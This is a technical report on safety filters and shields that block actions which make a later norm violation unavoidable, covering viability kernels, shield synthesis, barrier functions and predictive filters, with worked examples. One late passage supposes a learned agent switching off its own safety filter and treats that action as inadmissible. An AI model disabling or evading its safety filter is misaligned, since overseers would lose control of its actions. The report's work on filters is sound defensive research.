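# Blocking actions that make a later norm violation unavoidable: viability kernels and shields for learned agents

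## The question and the terms needed to state it

A safety filter is a component between an automatic agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and can stop or change the action before it takes effect. Engineers use such filters in robotics and vehicle control, and researchers now also attach them to agents built on language models.

Filters have particular difficulty with actions that break no rule when the agent takes them but leave it no way to avoid breaking one later. Two bodies of theory deal with such actions: viability theory, which belongs to the mathematics of control, and shielding, which grew out of formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and circuits. Both raise the practical question of whether a filter can recognise such an action and block it before a learned agent takes it. A learned agent is a system that acquired its way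 of choosing actions through training.

### A lawful action with no lawful continuation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and shuts the inlet valve under two rules. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out.

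Suppose the tank holds 94 litres, the valve has stayed shut for some time, nobody is drawing water, and the inflow will run at its maximum. The controller opens the valve, which breaks neither rule. The level is 96 litres after one second and 98 after two, both of which are allowed. For the third second, the controller must either shut the valve, which breaks the three-second rule, or keep it open, which brings the level to 100 litres and makes the tank overflow. A violation became unavoidable two seconds earlier, when the controller opened the valve.

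A filter that checks only the next state would predict 96 litres and let the valve open. It would first block an action at 98 litres, when every remaining action breaks a rule. The filter that Alshiekh and colleagues computed keeps the valve from opening at any level above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 litres raises the level to 99, just under the limit.

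A check that looks three seconds ahead would be enough for the tank, but other systems need more warning. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge and long before any sensor could register something abnormal. No fixed look-ahead suits every case, so both theories use a set of states instead. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one way of acting avoids a violation forever. A state outside the kernel is unviable. An action is admissible if it is certain to leave the system in the kernel, so opening the valve at 94 litres is not admissible.

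If the inflow had been 1 litre per second while someone ran a bath, the level would have stayed at 94 and nothing would have gone wrong. The filter refuses the opening even though a violation is not certain, because the controller cannot rule out the bad case. A disturbance is anything other than the agent's choice that affects the next state. A worst-case filter guards against every disturbance within a stated range, so it refuses some actions that would have turned out harmless.

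A disturbance can also leave an agent with no lawful option, even if the agent has made no new mistake. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) analysed this problem for drivers at traffic lights with badly timed amber phases. When the light turns amber, a driver may be too close to the junction to stop safely or comfortably and too far away to clear it before red. No filter could help at that moment, because it would have had to slow the car on the approach, while the light was still green.

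### Agents, learning and norms

A state is a description of the system detailed enough to predict what can happen next. In the tank problem, it includes the water level, the valve's position and the number of seconds since the valve last moved. The last two are needed because the three-second rule depends on them. An action is what the agent can choose at each step, here "open" or "closed". The environment is everything that responds to that choice. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state or history.

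The standard mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing P. It tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy to maximize the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent has to balance trying new actions to gather information, called exploration, against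 using the best actions it already knows. In the tank example, learning is useful because nobody has written down how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the rules about overflow and valve wear are known from the start.

Penalizing violations through the reward does not reliably prevent them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent learns by making mistakes, often several times, and that a designer can easily leave something out of the reward. Delay also weakens the penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives fifty steps after the fatal action counts for about 0.5 when the agent chooses that action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) note in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough penalty can make up for discounting, and they cite a proof that, in the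 basic setting, sufficient penalties make the best policy safe. But that result applies only to the policy at the end of successful learning, so it does not guarantee safety during learning or if learning stops early.

A norm, as the word is used here, is a rule on behaviour precise enough that any given course of events either violates it or does not. Formal verification expresses this with traces. A trace is the record of what the agent observed and did at every step, a norm is a set of allowed traces, and a violation is a trace outside the set. "The level stays below 100 litres" is the simplest type, since one can test it state by state. The valve rule concerns an order of events. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, Alshiekh and colleagues write half of it as

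G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the two steps after that.

Both rules are safety properties, meaning that any trace that violates one does so by a definite step, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The tank must be refilled at some time" is not a safety property, because the tank may still be refilled later. "Do not harm the user" is not yet a norm in this sense, because somebody must first settle which courses of events count as harm.

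The literature uses "safe" in two ways. Krasowski and colleagues call a state safe if it meets all the specifications at that moment. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reserve the term "safe set" for states from which the system can avoid failure at all future times. They warn against confusing the two, since a drone that has hit nothing is still unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. This report uses "constraint set" for the states in which no norm is being violated, so the drone is in the constraint set but outside the viability kernel.

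### What a filter does with a proposed action

Hsu and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, an intervention scheme that acts on the evaluation, and a fallback policy that the filter can use to keep the system safe when it overrides the agent. The filter can pass the action unchanged, block it, or replace it with another.

Blocking often happens before the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls this a pre-shield. At each step, the agent picks from a list of permitted actions. The paper's post-shield acts after the choice and either passes the action or substitutes a permitted one. The substitute can be a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking, or, as Krasowski and colleagues describe, the permitted action closest to the one the agent chose. A post-shield also works with an agent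 that has finished training and cannot take a list as input.

Blocking an action without replacing it is possible only when the agent can safely wait. A program about to delete a file can usually do nothing instead, but a car at speed keeps moving, so doing nothing is itself an action with consequences.

A filter can keep a robot from hitting anything by never letting it move, but the robot would then be useless. A useful filter must therefore also be permissive, meaning that it blocks little. A maximally permissive filter never interferes with a safe policy. How close a filter can come to this depends partly on what it can observe. A *latent* filter, for instance, receives a compressed encoding of the agent's observations, so it has to treat a harmless situation and a dangerous one alike if they produce the same encoding. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*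 (2026) examines how many harmless actions a filter must block because of the encoding.

### Where the two approaches came from

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began viability theory in the 1970s, mainly for economics and biology rather than machines. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) argued that nobody can predict economic and biological systems in the usual sense, because their future surroundings are unknown and their laws are only partly understood. Optimal control, the established method, assumes a decision maker who has information about the future and settles on a course at the outset. Viability theory assumes less, and looks for courses that respect given limits at every instant and for rules of adjustment that keep a system on one of them. In 1982, Aubin thought it was too early to apply the theory as engineers would. Control engineers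 have since adopted the viability kernel, and Hsu and colleagues treat it as another name for the largest possible safe set.

Shielding draws on earlier work on systems that move in discrete steps, such as production lines and computer hardware. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, modelled a process as a generator of strings of events. A supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. It has to keep every string within a "legal" set while disabling as little as possible. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that a reviewer for a leading journal declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the paper was accepted only by the third journal. They also describe a persistent practical obstacle, the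 size of the models. Ten machines with five states each already produce a model with about ten million states.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) developed a similar arrangement for hardware verification in *Shield Synthesis*. Some circuit designs are too complex to prove correct, so they proposed attaching a small component that enforces a few critical rules and changes the design's output only when necessary. In their example, a shield on a traffic-light controller must prevent both roads from having a green light at the same time. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor only disables events, whereas this shield must immediately substitute a corrected output and cannot halt. Alshiekh and colleagues later applied shields to learning agents instead of circuits. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to poor software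 support and the expertise needed to model the environment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can cover every policy that an agent might learn, including policies nobody has tried, which no experiment can do. But the proof relies on a model, and Krasowski and colleagues require that model to include everything the real system might do that is relevant to safety. If a faulty inlet let 3 litres per second into the tank, an opening at 93 litres would end in an overflow. The proof behind the 93-litre limit would still be correct for the modelled tank, but it would not apply to the real one.

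Simulations measure how often an agent breaks a norm, how often the filter intervenes, and how much reward the agent gives up. If the simulator uses the same model as the filter, an absence of violations mainly confirms that the code is correct, and the results for learning and task performance are more informative. A simulator that differs from the filter's model is a harder test of safety.

Trials on physical machines test the model itself and much of what a proof assumes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, lists several things a filter needs, including fresh estimates of the state, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own computation fails. However, such trials are few, and Hsu and colleagues observe that many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment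 can easily miss them.

For language-model agents, there is seldom a usable list of states or a trustworthy model of what an action will do. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the filter idea to conversation in a hypothetical example where the filter changes an assistant's sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The change prevents an accident that would have happened later, through the user's actions. Nobody can compute a viability kernel for that exchange as one can for a tank, so a filter has to rely on a prediction of how people will respond.

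Experiments can still measure how good the predictions are. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives a guardrail the user's instruction, the current screen and one candidate action, and the guardrail must allow or block the action. A second set of tasks keeps the instruction the same but changes the computer's environment so that an unsafe action looks reasonable at that moment, while a safe way to finish the job remains. Each of those tasks therefore starts in a state from which the agent can still avoid a violation. A good score is evidence about the situations in the benchmark, but it does not limit how often the guardrail will fail in others.

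## Theory: the states from which a violation can still be avoided

The water tank's limit of 93 litres took one line of arithmetic to calculate. Most systems' limits can't be calculated so simply, because the margin an agent needs now depends on what it can do at the next step, which depends on the step after that. Viability theory handles this by working on the whole set of states at once.

### Defining the kernel and computing it

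Let C be the constraint set, and let f(s, a, w) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and the disturbance is w. The viability kernel K is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in C at all future steps, whatever values the disturbance takes within its stated range. An action a is admissible in state s if f(s, a, w) lies in K for every w in that range.

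An action can keep the system in C for the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable, as the tank showed. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers systems without disturbances, which can stay in the kernel indefinitely but fail within a finite time once they leave it. With disturbances, no policy can guarantee safety outside the kernel, but lucky disturbances may still prevent the violation, as the running bath did for the tank.

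The definition of K refers to infinitely many future steps, which nobody can check one by one. Hsu and colleagues solve this with controlled invariance. A set is controlled-invariant if each of its states has an action that is certain to lead back into the set, so an agent there can stay in the set forever while looking only one step ahead. The viability kernel is the largest controlled-invariant set inside C.

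For a system with finitely many states, this gives an algorithm, which Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, states in the course of a paper on what makes something an agent. It starts with K₀ = C. Each round then keeps only the states that have an action certain to lead to a state still in the set:

Kₙ₊₁ = {s in Kₙ : for some action a, f(s, a, w) is in Kₙ for every w}

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing. One round is rarely enough, because removing a state can leave another state without a safe action. Each round before the last removes at least one state, so the number of these rounds cannot exceed the number of states. Tsiokos counts every successor with a probability above zero, however small. Filters that tolerate a small probability of violation need a different calculation.

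The states left at the end are exactly the kernel. Each has an action that is certain to keep the agent among these states, so a policy that always picks such an action never leaves C. If the algorithm removed a state in round n, the disturbance can cause a violation within n steps of that state, whatever the agent does.

### A car approaching a wall

A car is d cells from a wall and has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves that many cells towards the wall as its new speed. A violation occurs when d < 0. The constraint set therefore contains every state with d ≥ 0, even the one in which the car touches the wall at full speed (d = 0, v = 3).

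In the first round, the algorithm removes the three states in which even the hardest braking fails. At speed 3, braking reduces the speed to 2 and moves the car two cells, so the car hits the wall if d is 0 or 1. At speed 2, braking moves the car one cell, so it hits the wall if d is 0. The second round removes the state with d = 2 and speed 3. Braking from there takes the car to d = 0 at speed 2, which breaks no rule but was removed in the first round, so the car has no safe action left. A third round changes nothing.

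| Smallest d in the set at each speed | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 2 (viability kernel) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Viability kernel if the wall may advance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If the car is at d = 4 and speed 2 and accelerates, it arrives at d = 1 with speed 3. That state is lawful but outside the kernel, which requires d of at least 3 at that speed. Even if the car then brakes to speed 2, it goes through the wall, so the filter blocks the acceleration. Holding the speed leads to d = 2 at speed 2, and braking leads to d = 3 at speed 1. Both states are in the kernel, so both actions are admissible.

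Now suppose the wall may also move one cell closer in each step in which the car moves. A car braking from speed 3 can lose three cells of distance in the first step and two in the second before it stops, so it needs d to be at least 5. At speed 2, it needs d to be at least 2. In the state with d = 4 and speed 2, holding the speed could now leave the car at d = 1, one cell less than it needs at that speed, so braking is the only admissible action.

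If the wall could keep advancing while the car stood still, the kernel would be empty, because the car cannot reverse and the wall would eventually reach it. No filter could then guarantee that the car complies with the norm under these assumptions. A designer would have to give the car a reverse gear or justify assuming a narrower range of disturbances.

### Why it is enough to block the inadmissible actions

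Suppose the system starts in K and a filter blocks exactly the inadmissible actions. Every state in K has at least one admissible action, since otherwise the algorithm would have removed it, so the agent always has a move. Every admissible action leads to a state in K, so the system stays in K. Because K lies inside C, no violation ever occurs. This holds however the agent chooses among the admissible actions, whether its policy is fully trained, partly trained or even tries to cause a violation.

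This filter also blocks only the actions it must. An inadmissible action may take the system outside K, where the disturbance can force a violation, so any filter that allowed the action would lose its guarantee. Hsu and colleagues call a filter "perfect" if it overrides an action only when the action could take the system directly out of the kernel. Such a filter is perfect only relative to the model. They caution, for example, that a discrete-time model must also rule out violations between steps. Otherwise, a car that jumps three cells at once could pass through an obstacle in the middle cell without a collision occurring in the model.

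A perfect filter need not reduce the reward a learned agent earns in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes actions and learns from what happens after filtering. The paper proves that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one. It also proves that the best policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns the same expected return as the best policy that never violates the norm. This is because a safe policy uses only admissible actions, and the filter passes all of these unchanged.

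The theorem requires every training run to start inside the kernel. It covers the outcome of learning but not how long learning takes, and it does not show that the agent would be safe without the filter. An agent trained behind the filter may have learned to push towards the wall at every step, because the filter always braked for it.

### The safety value function

The kernel divides states into two classes and does not show how close a state is to the dividing line. For that, one needs a margin function m(s), which is zero or more inside the constraint set and negative outside it. For the car, the distance d will do. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin that the best policy can guarantee over the whole future from state s. It satisfies the recursion

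V(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w)) }

The inner minimum takes the worst disturbance for each action, and the maximum takes the action with the best worst case. The outer minimum keeps V from exceeding the present margin, so a state in which the car has already crashed never counts as safe. The kernel is the set of states where V is at least 0. An action is admissible if it keeps V at least 0 in the next state, whatever the disturbance.

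If the wall is stationary, V(s) is the distance left after the hardest possible braking, d − v(v − 1)/2. At d = 4 and speed 2, V is 3. Braking leads to a state with value 3, holding the speed leads to one with value 1, and accelerating leads to one with value −2, so the car would end up two cells beyond the wall. The recursion gives min{4, 3} = 3, which matches the formula.

To compute V, one starts from V₀ = m and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After n rounds, Vₙ is the largest margin that any policy can guarantee throughout the next n steps. The states where Vₙ is at least 0 are those that the removal algorithm keeps after n rounds, so the two procedures find the same kernel.

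Engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation that includes the outer minimum. Hsu and colleagues trace the method to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that one can replace the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. In a safety problem, the pursuer is the disturbance, which is chosen to drive the system toward a violation.

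The value function also supplies a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. The simplest filter allows the agent's action if the value stays at or above 0 and otherwise switches to the fallback. It interferes only at the edge of the kernel. Hsu and colleagues note that if the agent keeps trying to cross the edge, control switches back and forth between agent and fallback, and the machine moves erratically.

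### Smaller safe sets that are easier to compute

The toy car has a few relevant states, but real machines have continuous states. The standard method lays a grid over these states and stores a value at each grid point. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* for a model car on a race track with five state variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. As with the toy car, the safe region shrank away from the track's edges as speed increased.

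A sixth variable with 50 grid values would raise the number of points to about 8 billion. Each further variable multiplies the total again, so memory and computing time grow exponentially. A finer grid also requires smaller time steps. Wang and colleagues, like Hsu and colleagues, put the practical limit at about six variables. A robot with twelve joints needs at least 24, an angle and a speed for each joint.

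Engineers therefore often use a smaller set. The safety argument above works for any controlled-invariant set inside C, not only the largest one, but a filter based on a smaller set blocks some actions that would have been safe. In the extreme case, the filter never lets a robot move. Hsu and colleagues note that the safe set of such a filter contains only positions in which the robot stands still without touching anything.

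#### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes a smaller safe set with a formula. In discrete time and without disturbances, it is a function h(s) that is at least 0 only inside the constraint set and satisfies, wherever h(s) is at least 0,

maxₐ h(f(s, a)) ≥ β(h(s))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. The condition means that some action always keeps h from falling below β(h), and therefore from falling below 0. The filter permits only actions that do so.

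For the toy car with a fixed wall, h = d − 2v is a barrier function because braking never lowers h and a stationary car can keep it constant by staying put. The resulting safe set requires d to be at least 0, 2, 4 and 6 at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the kernel requires only 0, 0, 1 and 3. At d = 4 and speed 2, h is 0. Holding that speed would lower h to −2, so the filter requires braking, even though the car would still be in the kernel if it held its speed.

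The choice of β determines how early the filter begins to interfere. Suppose β(h) = h/2 and a car is at d = 10 with speed 2, where h = 6. The next value of h must be at least 3. Accelerating gives h = 1, so the filter blocks it, even though the new state, d = 7 at speed 3, would still be in the safe set. Holding the speed gives h = 4, so the filter permits it. The car therefore slows its approach gradually instead of braking suddenly at the edge of the safe set. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall. For many models of machines, finding the permitted action nearest to the agent's choice is then a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve within each control cycle.

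Finding a valid h is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues report that no universal formula exists. Several methods assume that the controls have no limits. When Wang and colleagues applied one to the race-track car, it classified many states outside the true kernel as safe because it ignored the limits on the car's braking and turning. A designer must therefore check the condition against the machine's real limits. Hsu and colleagues note that the safety value function, where it is smooth enough, is itself a barrier function that covers the whole kernel. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate V or h, usually without a guarantee that the result is correct.

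#### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each action by simulation instead of storing a safe set. It simulates the agent's proposed action followed by a fixed number of steps of the fallback policy. It passes the action if the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which an earlier check has already shown to work from the present state. Hsu and colleagues describe this basic version as model predictive shielding. If there are disturbances, the simulation must follow every state the system might reach rather than a single path.

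For the toy car, the natural fallback is to brake until the car stops. With three steps of braking, the predictive filter permits exactly the same actions as the kernel, because braking is the best policy available. With only two, it would never let the car reach speed 3, however distant the wall, because a car at that speed needs three steps to stop. A poorly chosen fallback can also make the filter block safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a 2026 review, compares three filters of this family by the conditions under which each leaves the controller's actions unchanged.

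Predictive filters can work even when nobody can compute a kernel in advance. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot in an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake to a stop within the space it has already seen to be free. If the robot starts at rest in free space, it never hits anything.

A theorem by Hsu and colleagues covers all these filters. Suppose a filter passes an action only if its fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this test. Then the system stays safe under any policy the agent follows, as long as it starts in a state where the fallback passes the filter's check. The filter must always keep the fallback available but may never need to use it.

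### What no policy can avoid and what the agent will not avoid

The kernel depends on what some policy could do, which may differ from what the agent will do. Suppose a learned agent holds its speed until the wall is at most one cell away, then brakes. At d = 4 and speed 2, it holds its speed and reaches d = 2. It holds again and reaches d = 0, where it brakes but hits the wall. The states at d = 4 and d = 2, both with speed 2, are nevertheless in the kernel. If the agent had braked once at d = 4, it would have continued at speed 1 and stopped in time. Should a filter at d = 4 block the choice to hold the speed, given that this agent will later crash?

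Moral philosophers have debated the same question about people since the 1970s. Holly Smith introduced the standard case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a Professor Procrastinate who is asked to comment on a student's paper. If she agrees and does the work, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a weaker reader and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but does not do the work, the student gets no job. She is able to do the work, but if she agrees, she will not do it.

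Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the outcome would in fact be better if she did. Both sides accept the same facts about what she can and will do, but they disagree about which of these facts determine her obligations.

Each view has awkward consequences. Possibilism can require a first step that will lead to disaster, as in versions of the story where the student's life depends on the comments. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate also has a conditional obligation to decline if she will not do the work. Actualism lets people escape obligations through their own bad character. It can even recommend that someone commit a murder if they would otherwise freely choose to kill ten people the next day. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, argued that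 the answer depends on the options under comparison. Procrastinate ought to agree and do the work, but if the choice is only between agreeing and declining, she ought to decline. This view required them to give up the principle that anyone who ought to do both of two things ought to do each of them.

A third group of views makes the answer depend on control. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, imagine a doctor whose patient needs two injections. Two doses of one drug cure him completely, two doses of another cure him partly, and anything else kills him. The doctor will finish the partial cure if she starts it, but if she starts the complete cure, she will withhold the second dose. Cohen and Timmerman argue that her future lapse should count only if she cannot prevent it now. So she ought to start the complete cure if she could form an intention today that would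 carry her through both doses, and otherwise the partial one.

For the car, this test supports relying on the kernel as long as the filter stays in control. At d = 4 the filter can let the agent hold its speed, because it can still intervene later. At d = 2 it blocks a further step at speed 2 and brakes, which brings the car to d = 1 at speed 1, where it can still stop. The filter can override the agent's bad habit, so it doesn't have to treat the habit as fixed. Similarly, Procrastinate could safely agree if a colleague had promised to write the comments whenever she had not begun by the last possible day.

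The case is different for a filter that checks one action and then has no further influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a friend who advises Procrastinate and knows that no advice will make her do the work. Even possibilists can accept that the friend should tell her to decline. The one-time filter is in the same position, so at d = 4 it should require braking. But determining this requires a prediction of the agent's policy, which may change with every round of training. Guarding against every possible later choice instead would leave no state safe, since even a stationary car could later accelerate into the wall. A filter that continues to control the agent's actions doesn't need to predict the policy, because the kernel depends only on the car, the wall and the norm, and can be calculated once for all policies.

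A designer should rely on the kernel only if the filter will be working at the later step, will recognize the state in time, and can carry out the fallback without the agent's cooperation. If the fallback needs a person to respond within a minute, that response is part of the disturbance, and the designer has to allow for the person not responding. The model should also include the agent's ability to interfere with the filter. An action that would switch the filter off leads to a state in which nothing restrains the agent's later choices, so the filter should treat that action as inadmissible.

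## Theory: shields computed from a written rule, and how they compare with viability kernels

Computing a viability kernel starts from a constraint set, so somebody must first decide for every state whether an agent in it is violating a norm. Many norms are not stated as a verdict on each state. Suppose an agent in a corridor must reach the exit within three moves of an alarm. Whether it has broken this rule depends on when the alarm sounded as well as on its position. A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a rule of this kind and a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues worked out the construction for learning agents, and the corridor example is small enough to work through by hand.

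The corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the exit at cell 0. At the start of each round, the alarm either sounds or stays silent. The agent hears which, then moves one cell left or right or stays where it is. If the alarm sounds while the agent is away from the exit, it has three moves to get there, counting the move in that round.

### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic builds formulas from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. The corridor example uses two propositions: "alarm", which is true in a round when the alarm sounds, and "exit", which is true when the agent begins the round in cell 0. Formulas combine propositions with ordinary connectives (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", → means "if … then") and temporal operators (X means "at the next step", G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", U means "until").

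Alshiekh and colleagues explain the notation by building up a formula. The formula r holds if r is true at the first step, and Xg holds if g is true at the second. So r ∨ Xg holds if at least one of these is the case, and G(r ∨ Xg) requires the same at every step of the trace. In this notation, the corridor rule is

G(alarm → (exit ∨ X exit ∨ XX exit ∨ XXX exit))

If the rule had F exit after the arrow, with no deadline, it would not be a safety property, because the agent could always still leave later.

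A program translates the formula into an automaton, because a shield cannot recheck the formula against a trace that grows every round. The automaton has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state and a failure state, and a table that gives the next memory state after each round. The rule holds as long as the automaton stays out of the failure state. Standard procedures can translate any safety property written in linear temporal logic into such an automaton.

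The corridor rule needs four memory states: no alarm pending, two moves left, one move left, and failed. If the alarm sounds and the agent's next move does not take it to the exit, the memory changes from "no alarm pending" to "two moves left". Each further move that misses the exit brings it one state closer to "failed", and reaching the exit resets it. A second alarm while the first is pending changes nothing, since the first deadline comes sooner. These four states record everything about the past that affects whether the agent can still comply.

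### From the automaton to a list of allowed actions

The automaton contains no information about corridors, so it does not rule out that an agent in cell 9 could reach the exit in one move. The corridor layout comes from a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The abstraction may leave out detail, but it must allow every course of events that can really happen.

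The program then combines the two into a product, in which each state pairs a cell with a memory state. The corridor's product has 29 states: ten with no alarm pending, nine with an alarm pending and two moves left, nine with an alarm pending and one move left, and the failure state. Cell 0 has no states with a pending alarm because arriving there cancels it. The product for the hot-water tank has 602 states.

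On this product, the program sets up a safety game between the environment and the agent. In each round the environment chooses an observation, here alarm or silence, and the agent then chooses a move. The environment wins if play ever reaches the failure state, and the agent wins if it never does. A real alarm is not an opponent, but a strategy that wins against the most hostile environment also works in every other one. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone in wind. If the drone heads north, it arrives in the cell either to the north or to the north-east. The ordinary model assigns each outcome a probability, which the game replaces with a choice by the environment.

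The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. The removal algorithm from the previous section finds it, with one change to suit the order of play. In each round, the algorithm keeps a state if, for each observation, the agent has a move that leads to a state still in the set.

| Cells still in the set | No alarm pending | Two moves left | One move left |
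|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| After round 1 | 0–9 | 1–9 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0–9 | 1–2 | 1 |
| After round 3 (winning region) | 0–3 | 1–2 | 1 |

With one move left, only an agent in cell 1 can reach the exit. With two left, the agent must be in cell 1 or 2, so that its next move can take it to the exit or cell 1. The third round applies the same reasoning to states before the alarm sounds, where the agent is safe in cells 0 to 3. A fourth round removes no further states.

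Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and the alarm is silent. Moving right to cell 4 breaks no rule, but if the alarm sounded at the start of the next round, three moves would bring the agent only to cell 1. The shield therefore blocks the move right and allows the other two. If the alarm sounds while the agent is in cell 3, the shield allows only the move left. If it sounds while the agent is in cell 2, the shield still lets the agent wait for one move, because the two remaining moves are enough to reach the exit.

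Let g be the current product state, l the observation, a an action and δ(g, l, a) the next product state. The allowed actions are those for which δ(g, l, a) lies in the winning region W. The program can compute and store them in advance for every g and l.

The computation also shows in advance whether a shield is possible. If the agent had to start work in cell 5, for example, no strategy could guarantee compliance. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical answer in such cases is to relax the safety requirement, for instance by extending the deadline to five moves.

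### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the list before it chooses, while a post-shield uses the list to correct the choice afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn either kind into the other. The choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged form the pre-shield's list, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once someone specifies what replaces a choice that is not on the list. Whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses therefore doesn't change which actions count as safe, but it does affect learning.

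A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues report that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield is easier to attach, but the designer has to decide how to reward an action that never took place. Suppose the agent in cell 3 chooses to move right and the shield makes it stay. The designer can penalize the choice of "right", so the agent can learn that the move is bad without making it. Or the designer can give "right" the reward that staying earned. The agent may then keep choosing "right" indefinitely, since in cell 3 it has the same effect as "stay". Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to remain in place after training under either scheme, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the agent gives up the unsafe choice.

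They also propose that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first allowed one. The agent's ranking then influences which action replaces its first choice if that is blocked, and the agent can learn about several actions in one step.

Wherever the shield is placed, the agent needs to observe the memory state as well as its own position. In cell 2, moving right is allowed when no alarm is pending and forbidden when two moves are left. If the agent observed only the cell number, the same choice would have different effects that its observations couldn't explain. If it observes both, learning converges as it does with the filters of the previous section, provided that the shield's method of choosing substitute actions doesn't change over time.

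### Why the winning region is a viability kernel

Each state of the product includes everything about the past that matters to the rule, so a rule about histories becomes a constraint set containing every product state except failure. The environment's choices are the disturbance, and an agent's strategy is a policy. With these substitutions, the definition of the winning region becomes the definition of the viability kernel under worst-case disturbance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) states this correspondence directly and identifies both the winning region and the viability kernel with the largest controlled-invariant set.

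The calculations match too. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, compute safe states for miniature race cars. For a car subject to disturbances, they start from the constraint set and repeat

Kₙ₊₁ = {s in Kₙ : for every w, some action a gives f(s, a, w) in Kₙ}

If s is a product state and w is "alarm" or "silence", this is exactly the calculation in the table.

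In this formula the agent reacts to a disturbance it has already seen, whereas the formula in the previous section required a single action that works against every disturbance. Control theorists call the resulting set a discriminating kernel if the agent sees the disturbance first, and a leadership kernel if the agent has to commit to an action first.

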